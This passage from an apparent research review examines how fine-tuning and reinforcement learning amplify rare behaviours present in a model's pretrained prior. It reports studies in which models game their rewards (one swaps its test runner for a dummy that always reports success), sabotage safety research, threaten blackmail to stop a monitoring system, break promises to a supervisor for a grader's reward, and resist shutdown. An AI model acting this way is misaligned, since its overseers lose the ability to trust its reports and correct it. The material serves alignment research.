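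The post's argument depends heavily on the assumption that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. The post also treats the two kinds of skill as completely separate, which it concedes is probably unrealistic. A commenter objected that reward-seeking might merely rely on local skill, in which case the extra reasoning would be a burden with no benefit. The commenter also noted that arithmetic transfers widely too, so usefulness across many tasks isn't unique to reward-seeking.

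The equations also describe average updates, so they reinforce even a one-in-a-billion pattern slightly at every step, whereas a real run would have to sample the pattern first. The key-and-hammer experiment supports the idea that successes on different tasks can add up, since the models learned the switch for all nine obstacles together. But nobody has tested the predicted relationship between the variety of tasks and the rarity of the pattern on a language model. The post proposes testing this by fine-tuning models to seek reward at various starting rates, then training them on different numbers of tasks.

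### Changing the prior through pretraining data

If the prior matters this much, developers might make a model safer by changing the prior before reinforcement learning begins. Marks and colleagues cite *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) in support of adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training data. The study compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of pretraining. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added synthetic articles and stories, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced a high-stakes choice. The AIs behaved badly in the stories added for one model and well in those added for the other.

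They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was a misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown, that is useful for many goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
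|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then received the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses. A large difference remained afterwards. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model with well-behaved AIs in its data chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model with ordinary data.

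But the model that had read about badly behaved AIs also ended up better than the one with ordinary data. If fine-tuning preserved the order of the priors, that model should have ended up worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing bad behaviour early may make it easier for later training to target. So the prior had a lasting effect, though not always in the direction its content would suggest. They trained only one model of each kind, and their questions ask a model to pick an action from a list, which is much easier than behaving well in a long task.

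They also used no reinforcement learning, so they didn't test whether the new prior would survive a reward that favoured something else. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on documents from the same collection, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training. On questions like Tice's, the model trained on good examples still did best and the one trained on bad examples worst, but by smaller margins. In more realistic conversations the two usually scored about the same, and on tasks where the model acts on its own, neither differed significantly from a model that had seen no such documents. Beyond the original questions, the amount of reinforcement learning had more effect than the documents did.

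Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got a more encouraging result in *Teaching Claude Why*. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which reduced its blackmail rate in a test scenario from 65% to 19%. Improvements of this kind persisted through reinforcement learning. The team believes that Claude 4 had misbehaved in such scenarios mainly because its safety training didn't cover them, so it fell back on what its pretraining data had led it to expect of AIs. However, Geodesic Research points out that Anthropic's test didn't include reinforcement learning that pushed the model toward misbehaviour. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a good prior survives reinforcement learning than it would be if the training had opposed that prior.

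### When the prior lasts and when it only delays

If a rare behaviour earns more reward than its rivals and sometimes turns up, the prior mostly delays it. Larger budgets shorten the delay. If the threshold of 35 successful groups held for commercial models, which nobody has tested, a run with a billion attempts would probably learn a behaviour that succeeds about once in 30 million. The delay may also be shorter than the starting probability suggests, because practice on one problem can make success on others more likely. If the delay is longer than any run developers can afford, the model in practice won't learn the behaviour until they can afford a longer run.

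When two behaviours earn the same reward, more training does not push the rarer one to catch up. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) show that the prior has a strong influence in this situation, and that it takes little to change that. They invented a dispatcher job in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Before fine-tuning, they trained some models on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on text about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

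In new cases where the principles conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The examples fit both motives, so the earlier reading determined which one each group followed. The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit over the charter. Charter-following in the first group fell from 90% to 13%. Spread evenly over the 164 examples, that 60-fold drop in the odds requires each one to shift them by only about 2.5%.

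Those examples came from outside the model, so the model didn't have to discover the profitable choice for itself. Reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases alone still eroded the prior in a 26-billion-parameter model, though it should have left the prior intact. After supervised fine-tuning, the gap in charter-following between the model that had read about the charter and one that had read unrelated text was 34 percentage points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gap was 8 points, and both models mostly chose profit. Picking the cheapest crew means comparing one number, whereas the charter requires several checks in order, so the simpler rule may have started to earn reward sooner. Two motives that earn equal reward once mastered can still differ in how quickly a model learns to act on them, and that difference can erode a prior.

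The change would also have been hard to notice in conversation, because the model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time endorsed it at about the same rate when asked.

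## How flawed rewards amplify rare harmful behaviour

Suppose a base model does something harmful in one response out of a million. If fine-tuning conditions the model on an event, such as passing a test, elementary probability limits how common the harm can become. This limit is useful if the event was already fairly likely, but it doesn't rule out any level of harm if the event was as rare as the harm itself.

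### How far conditioning can amplify a behaviour

Let $H$ be the harmful behaviour, $E$ the event, and $q$ the base model's probability of $E$. The harm and the event can't occur together more often than the harm occurs at all, so

$$P(H\mid E) = \frac{P(H \text{ and } E)}{P(E)} \le \frac{P(H)}{q}.$$

Conditioning therefore multiplies the probability of any behaviour by at most $1/q$. If 1% of the base model's responses pass the test, the probability of a harmful response can rise from one in a million to at most one in ten thousand. A service answering a billion requests might then produce 100,000 harmful responses instead of 1,000. If only one response in a million passes, the upper limit on that probability is 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

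KL-regularised reinforcement learning has a similar limit when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its optimum multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}/Z$. The numerator is at most $e^{1/\beta}$, and $Z$ is an average of numbers no smaller than 1, so the factor can't exceed $e^{1/\beta}$. When $\beta$ is 0.1, the limit is about 22,000. Response B in the earlier example came close to this limit because it received the full reward and almost everything else received none.

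With pass-or-fail rewards, both limits apply. If the base model passes with probability $q$, the optimum multiplies the probability of each passing response by

$$\frac{e^{1/\beta}}{1-q+q\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

which is never more than $e^{1/\beta}$ or $1/q$. When $q$ is 0.01 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is just under 100, far below 22,000. A weak penalty is therefore less dangerous on tasks that the base model already solves fairly often.

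### Whether the harm earns the reward

Hard conditioning multiplies the probability of a harmful response by exactly $P(E\mid H)/q$, where $P(E\mid H)$ is the chance that a harmful response passes and $q$ is the share of all responses that pass. The table shows how this changes the probability of a one-in-a-million harm when $q$ is 1%.

| Chance that a harmful response passes | Factor | Frequency of harm afterwards |
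|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 in a million |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million |

The bound is tight if the harmful behaviour itself earns the reward, as when a program tampers with its own tests so that they always pass. It is loose for behaviour that doesn't affect the reward. An insult in a code comment doesn't change the test results, so conditioning on passing would leave insults about as common as before. If a grader marks insults down, conditioning on a high grade makes them rarer.

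After conditioning, the frequency of hacks is their share of the responses that pass. Suppose hacks make up one response in a million and always pass. If honest solutions make up 1% of responses, about one passing response in 10,000 is a hack. If honest solutions are also one in a million, half of the passing responses are hacks. The rarity of hacks in the base model therefore gives the least protection on tasks that the model can hardly do honestly, and developers often use reinforcement learning to improve performance on such tasks.

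*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reached a similar conclusion for settings where some states display a falsely high reward. An agent that picks at random among states with rewards above a threshold does well if genuine high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. If there are at least as many corrupt states as states above the threshold, the paper's guarantee no longer limits how badly the agent can do.

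### Quantilizers

At a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presented a proposal for safer AI based on this kind of bound. Her proposed system, a quantilizer, ranks possible actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction $q$ of some trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take. This is the same as conditioning the trusted distribution on a high score. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that choosing from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of following the trusted distribution, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times.

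The guarantee is attractive because it covers harms that nobody has identified. A quantilizer gives no action more than $1/q$ times its original probability, so any non-negative measure of harm can grow by at most that factor on average. An agent that always takes the action it rates highest has no such limit, because that action could do enormous hidden harm. The forum post *when to use quantilization* points out that many schemes for mixing reward with imitation have the same weakness, since they can also settle on one action.

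*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests building a quantilizer by drawing many samples from a language model and keeping one of the best. Restricting the choice to the top thousandth takes about a thousand samples, so the method needs a lot of compute. It also becomes riskier as it becomes more capable, because a demanding filter may select what a brilliant biologist would write on an unusually good day, or what a deceptive AI imitating one would write. A commenter on the post worried less about the filter than that the training distribution might not be safe to begin with.

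*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a related problem. Developers can make a quantilizer perform better by having it choose from a smaller top fraction, and this seems to work until the system fails, possibly suddenly. Suppose one response in a million is a hack that scores higher than any honest response. As the fraction shrinks, the measured score keeps rising, but so does the share of hacks, from one in 10,000 among the top 1% to one in ten among the top hundred-thousandth and all of the top millionth.

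The guarantee also weakens when an agent quantilizes one decision at a time. If it chooses from the better half of its options at each of ten decisions, the probability of a particular sequence of choices can grow by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The probability of a harmful plan made of ten ordinary-looking steps could rise from 1 in 1,024 to 1. To keep the factor at 2, the agent would have to quantilize over whole plans.

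Hidden benefits cause a subtler problem because they might offset equally large hidden harms in ordinary actions, making the average effect look harmless. Choosing actions by a score that measures neither could keep the harms and lose the benefits. *when to use quantilization* concludes that only plain imitation has a guarantee if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

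Quantilizers were a theoretical proposal, but chatbot developers soon faced a practical version of the same trade-off. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a model optimises an imperfect reward. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones.

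The smaller model's score kept rising, while the true score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the true score in terms of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the gain was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets. The team found the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

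Best-of-$n$ sampling can't multiply the probability of any response by more than $n$, because the response must first appear among the $n$ samples. Quantilizers have the same kind of guarantee. It limits how common a rare response can become, but it doesn't ensure that the selected responses are good, and the true score under best-of-$n$ sampling still fell.

Gao and colleagues think the true score fell mainly because optimisation produced responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so a reward model could learn to score longer answers higher and keep doing so after extra length has stopped helping. If the reward model's errors had been noise unrelated to quality, the true score would have kept rising, only more slowly than the measured one.

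Later work extended these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn directly from preferences without a separate reward model. More recently, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a model can safely move given the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

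$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Moving further than about $\log M$ brings no more true reward and risks exploiting errors.

They tested the dependence on $M$ using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak true reward. Their upper and lower bounds imply that ten times as much data supports only 1.2 to 2.3 more nats of divergence, enough to select among roughly three to ten times as many samples. They tested best-of-$n$ and exact reweighting of sampled responses, and left human preferences and real policy training to future work.

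### When extreme errors dominate

The damage an imperfect reward can do depends heavily on how often its errors are extreme. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as a response's true value plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed and true values are not, an extremely high reward almost always comes from an extreme error. Similarly, if two people have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it, whereas two people with a combined height of four metres are probably both tall. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with such heavy-tailed errors, conditioning on ever higher rewards yields responses that are, on average, no better than the base model's. If the errors are light-tailed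 enough and independent of true value, the same conditioning improves the true value without limit, provided that it has no upper bound.

A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a pretrained model's chance of getting a reward above $t$ is $1/t^3$. Fine-tuning it to get rewards above 1,000 in one response out of a hundred would raise its average reward by more than 10, at a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. Getting rewards above a million in one response out of 100,000 would also add more than 10, at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. With such a reward, the normalising constant $Z$ is infinite, so the formula for the Bayesian optimum no longer applies.

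Rewards above a million are ten trillion times as common under the second model as under its base, even though the KL divergence between the two is small. KL divergence is an average, so it can hide huge changes in rare behaviour. A model within 1 nat of its base could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to about 9.5%. But if conditioning produces a divergence of 1 nat, the event conditioned on must have had a probability of 37% under the base, so no behaviour can become more than 2.7 times as common.

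"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing of value, not necessarily that it causes a disaster. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. When they searched for inputs that the 7-billion-parameter Starling model would overrate, the highest-scoring one was only about 2 points above a typical response. Using it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. They couldn't search every input, so the model may overrate others by more.

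Light tails alone aren't enough, because errors may depend on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, a grader judges excellent and terrible responses exactly but makes large random errors about mediocre ones. The highest scores then go to mediocre responses that the grader happened to overrate. They suspect that a similar dependence explains why the true score fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

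Verifiable rewards of 0 or 1 can't have heavy tails, so this problem doesn't arise for them. Developers can cap other rewards, but a cap may create a new flaw. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### Why closeness to an imitator may not be enough

The bounds all depend on the base model's probability of harm. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) raises the concern that the base model may be much more likely to take a harmful action than the people it imitates.

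Suppose a trusted person would never take some action, but a model that imitates the person gives it a small probability. A tuned model that behaves exactly like the imitator has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person. Pretraining does little to prevent this, since it mainly penalises a model for giving too little probability to things the person does.

Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. Every explanation has a variant that makes the same predictions until some new event occurs, then predicts that people will maximise the reward. If describing the event and the switch takes 20 extra bits, the variant starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Data from before the event can't reduce that share, because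 both explanations predict it equally well. Once the event occurs, reinforcement learning can amplify the reward-maximising behaviour with a KL divergence from the imitator of about 20 bits, or 14 nats.

More training data helps little. It makes simple new events rarer but never eliminates them, and the safe limit on divergence grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. The proof uses an imitator that cannot be built, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to real language models.

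To test whether something similar happens in practice, the team trained Mixtral 8x7B to play a teacher in conversations with a student, also played by Mixtral. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The team built the network so that its total divergence from the base model over a conversation couldn't exceed a fixed limit.

When allowed a KL divergence of 20 nats from the base model, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and short exchanges left room for more of them. The first few silences accounted for much of the divergence, because after them the base model was likely to continue the pattern. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat version about 89% of the time and to the 10-nat version 85% of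 the time.

A divergence budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain when its original probability was one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the tuned model was closer to the base model than to the people it had learned from. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low average divergence per token did not prevent it.

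The proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator would ask a person for help. A model kept close to this imitator would, with high probability, be at least as close to the trusted people being imitated. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for language models.

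### What staying close can still achieve

Even so, limited selection from a well-behaved base model can deliver most of the benefit with much less risk. In the best-of-$n$ formula of Gao and colleagues, stopping at half the distance $d$ at which the true score peaks gives three quarters of the peak gain with a quarter of the KL divergence. For example, if the score peaked at about 8,100 samples, choosing the best of 19 would achieve three quarters of the improvement. This could make any behaviour at most 19 times as common, compared with up to 8,100 times when choosing the best of 8,100.

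This defence requires harm to be rare in the situations where people will use the model, including unfamiliar ones. It also requires a limit that covers the whole task and restricts how much more common any behaviour can become, since a limit on average divergence still allows large changes in rare behaviour. Many reasoning models fall outside this defence because their developers train them for a long time without a KL penalty. Honest success may still be common enough on their tasks to keep amplification low, but developers would have to measure that.

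### Reward hacks before and after training

Coding models appear to hack their rewards occasionally before reinforcement learning and sometimes much more often afterwards. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning in an environment that allowed hacking, and tested them on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Hacking rose from 4% to 41% in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Part of this increase came from supervised fine-tuning, but in Qwen3-8B the rate was still 3% after that stage and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning.

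*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, hacked in 0.4% to 0.8% of cases. R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, hacked in 12% to 16%. All of their training after pretraining differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

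*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the reward matters. The study used two models trained to follow a particular character, one based on assigned rules and the other on rules grounded in values. Both rarely hacked at first. After reinforcement learning that rewarded hacks, the assigned-rules model hacked in 52% of cases and the values-based model in 13%, on a coding test whose checks conflict with the instructions. After ordinary coding training with the same recipe, the rates were 0.5% and 6.4%. On a second test of this kind, ordinary training reduced hacking in both models.

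These increases are modest compared with what the bounds allow. A rise from 3% to 38% is a factor of about 13. If only hacks earned the reward, the optimum could produce that rise with a $\beta$ as high as 0.33. The hacks were also common enough at the start to appear readily in training samples. None of these experiments shows what happens to a harm that starts at one in a million, and measuring one would take millions of samples.

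Training on easier tasks appears to reduce reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that easier coding problems slowed hacking, made it less common overall and preserved the performance gains. Doubling training from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the hacking rate, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking. This fits the $1/q$ bound, because training can amplify a hack less when the model often succeeds honestly.

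## Whether trained models generalise like conditioned predictors

Two coding models may cheat on their tests equally often and still behave very differently elsewhere. One may have become generally dishonest, while the other has only learned that cheating works when a program checks the answer. Both get the same reward, so we can't tell them apart by their behaviour on the training tasks.

More training of the same kind doesn't help, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They compare a model that does what its developers intend with a reward-seeker, which does what it believes its grader (the automatic process that scores its outputs) will reward. Like the helpful AI and the pretender, the two respond identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended. A similar problem arose with a game-playing program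 that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. It learned to run to the right, which looked the same as going for the coin until the coin was placed elsewhere.

The formula for the optimum can't distinguish them either, because it applies to each prompt separately. So researchers have to test trained models in situations the reward never covered.

### Predictions for new situations

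If fine-tuning works like conditioning, each rewarded response serves as evidence about who would write it. Traits that go together in human writing should then change together, even if the reward concerns only one of them. Changing what a response implies about its author should also change what the model learns from the response. The persona selection model makes much the same predictions about the Assistant.

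A reward-seeker's behaviour should instead depend on what it believes about grading. The behavioral selection model also allows for a mixture of narrow habits, each of which earns reward on some tasks and carries over only to similar tasks.

| New situation | Conditioned predictor | Reward-seeker | Narrow habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation, after training that rewarded cheating | Acts like someone who cheats | Changes little unless the conversation seems graded | Changes little |
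| The training prompts had allowed the cheating | Character changes less | Still seeks reward | Still has the habit |
| The model learns that the grader wants something else | Depends on the character | Switches to what the grader wants | Changes little |

These possibilities overlap, because a conditioned predictor could play a character who cares mostly about grades. A single model could also fit different columns in different settings.

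### Emergent misalignment

The best-known evidence for inference about character comes from a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes recommended enslaving humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misbehaviour caused by training on a narrow task.

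At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme. A model can give bad car advice without recommending crime, but a person who deliberately gives harmful advice about brakes might well do the same about money.

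Wang and colleagues got a similar result from reinforcement learning. They trained o3-mini, a small reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The grader gave only a score and no example of a malicious character to copy, yet the model became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona or referred to characters that people use to get around a model's safeguards. This suggests that the model already had a representation of such characters, which a small amount of information could activate.

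The misalignment was also easy to reverse, which is harder to explain as conditioning. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it in the model trained on 6,000 insecure ones. A Bayesian posterior doesn't depend on the order of the evidence, so the 120 secure examples should have made little difference unless each was far more informative than an insecure one. Training gives recent examples more influence than conditioning would, and a model may stop learning much from insecure examples once it predicts them well.

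### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They trained it on activity produced by pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features. They compared the model's activity before and after training on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most.

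The researchers tested whether a feature affected behaviour by strengthening or weakening it while the model was writing. Of the ten features with the largest effects, the most powerful was one they named the toxic persona, which responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Several of the other nine responded to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

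This is good evidence that narrow training can act through a character learned in pretraining. However, an autoencoder trained on pretraining text would tend to miss any concept that first appeared during fine-tuning. The features it found did affect behaviour, but there may have been other causes it couldn't represent.

Later work found similar features in open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the rate to 62% without any harmful training, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features protect a model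 against misalignment but can't cause much of it.

Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model had written from the same content did.

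Conditioning could explain why the web pages and the answers had different effects. A harmful answer to a user is evidence about the Assistant, whereas a web page about a villain is only evidence that villains exist, which pretraining had already covered. But a model had written the answers, so they also differed from the web pages in writing style. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the format or the writing style was responsible.

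### Why a request changes what the model learns

A model can learn something different from the same harmful response if the prompt includes a request for it. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training to request or permit the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction when people use the model.

Suppose 1% of the characters a model might play are malicious, and that malicious characters write insecure code 80% of the time and ordinary ones 5% of the time. Two insecure responses raise the probability of a malicious character from 1% to 72%. Now suppose the prompt asks for insecure code, perhaps for a security lesson, and malicious characters provide it 95% of the time and ordinary ones 90%. Two insecure responses then raise the probability only to about 1.1%, because ordinary characters write insecure code almost as often as malicious ones when asked.

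The training loss suggests a simpler explanation. If a model gives a response a probability of 1%, its loss on that response is 4.6. If an instruction raises the probability to 90%, the loss is only 0.1, so training has much less to change. Any changes it does make may also depend on the instruction.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports results that fit this simpler explanation at least as well. Models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious and evil behaved normally without it. But telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, so they had learned the behaviour but did not show it in ordinary conversations. Telling them that they wrote secure code also brought some of it back. That prompt is hardly evidence of malice, which suggests that the models had partly associated the misbehaviour with coding.

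### Reward hacking and wider misbehaviour

Most of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on text the model did not generate. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train real products. The team first told the model about possible reward hacks, either in synthetic documents or in the prompt. After the model learned to hack, it also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. Inoculation prompting let the model keep hacking but prevented most of the other misbehaviour.

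This result fits well with an explanation based on inference about character. The hacks earned reward with or without the inoculation prompt, so reward alone can't explain why only one of the models became broadly misaligned.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by cheating, and hinted at two ways to cheat. After only 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They also scored higher on measures of misalignment, including whether they would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt also cheated, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that had never learned to cheat.

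The team then tried to give the same permission before reinforcement learning, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak well of hacking, even in a debate, and approved more of its own hacks. But after learning to hack, models that had read the documents were more misaligned than models that hadn't, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. If their statements had reflected the prior that governs generalisation, learning to hack should have done less harm to their character.

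Documents did change how training generalised when they created a new association. One set described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to hack, a model that had read these documents justified actions by their consequences much more often, while learning to hack had no such effect on a model that hadn't read them. Jose and Stastny suggest that pretraining had already linked hacking with bad character, and that 200 million tokens of documents weren't enough to break the link. If so, the prior did determine how training generalised, but what the model said about hacking was a poor guide to that prior. They tested only one model and one set of tasks, so a larger or better-designed set of documents might still break the link.

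### When hacking doesn't spread

Yudelson and Ivanov got a very different result in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b on varied coding tasks with many possible hacks, and let the models discover the hacks themselves. The gpt-oss model often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. In one case, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

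Both models also cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game against a strong computer opponent. But they showed essentially no wider misalignment, even on the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues used. The same two base models did become misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on bad examples.

Yudelson and Ivanov then tried the reverse of inoculation by telling the model, partway through training, that hacking was unacceptable and a clear sign of a misaligned AI. A character who cheats after such a warning is presumably worse than one who cheats without it, so if training worked like conditioning, misalignment should have increased. Hacking fell briefly and then recovered, and the misalignment scores barely changed. The models never mentioned the warning in the transcripts the team read, and may have learned to ignore it. Even so, this is some of the strongest evidence against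 the idea that models infer a character during reinforcement learning.

The models didn't behave like determined reward-seekers either. On unfamiliar tasks they often tried one hack and gave up, even when they could have found an easy way to cheat by looking through the files. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a collection of tricks and a mild tendency to use them.

It isn't clear why the two results differ. Telling a model about hacks in advance might lead it to treat hacking as a character trait, although Yudelson and Ivanov note that misalignment has also appeared when the prompt described the hacks and no synthetic documents were used. The UK AI Security Institute's reproduction, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found consistent hacking but inconsistent misalignment in open models. According to Jose and Stastny, it also found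 no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post knew of several failed, unpublished attempts to cause emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, so the published results may make the effect look more common than it is.

One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning reinforces only what the model samples, whereas supervised fine-tuning can train it on malicious text it didn't write. If a model cheats while writing like a practical engineer, its villainous personas may never appear in the samples and so never be rewarded. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning led to stronger misalignment in models without safety training, which presumably produced more harmful text to begin with. Safety training made little difference in supervised fine-tuning.

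### Training for good character

Good behaviour might spread in the same way as bad behaviour. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) added a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare to OpenAI's usual mixture. They compared the resulting model with one that had received the same amount of reinforcement learning without the added training. The model with the added training did better on 44 of 53 evaluations outside the training data, including tests of deception and reward hacking.

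Training only on health conversations improved behaviour on unrelated subjects, and training without any health or science conversations still improved answers about health. We would expect both results if the model had learned that the Assistant is honest and careful, but narrow habits can't easily explain them.

A reward-seeking model might also have improved, because the training taught that graders like honesty and many of the evaluations probably looked like tests. The study didn't check how the model would behave if it believed the grader preferred something else.

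The new model was also harder to push into harmful behaviour with hostile prompts, but just as responsive to helpful ones. It also resisted harmful fine-tuning better, particularly on subjects outside medicine. But the comparison model in that experiment had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may have come partly from reinforcement learning in general.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

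Højmark and colleagues tested beliefs about graders directly. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic news articles, textbooks and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted and included no examples of an AI obeying either one. If both copies then followed the grader's supposed preference, a tendency to obey the leadership couldn't explain it.

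They applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on ability and included no safety training. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The results changed much less over training when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the model hadn't simply become better at following any authority it had read about.

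The most worrying result concerned honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the work. The table shows how often it broke that promise.

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

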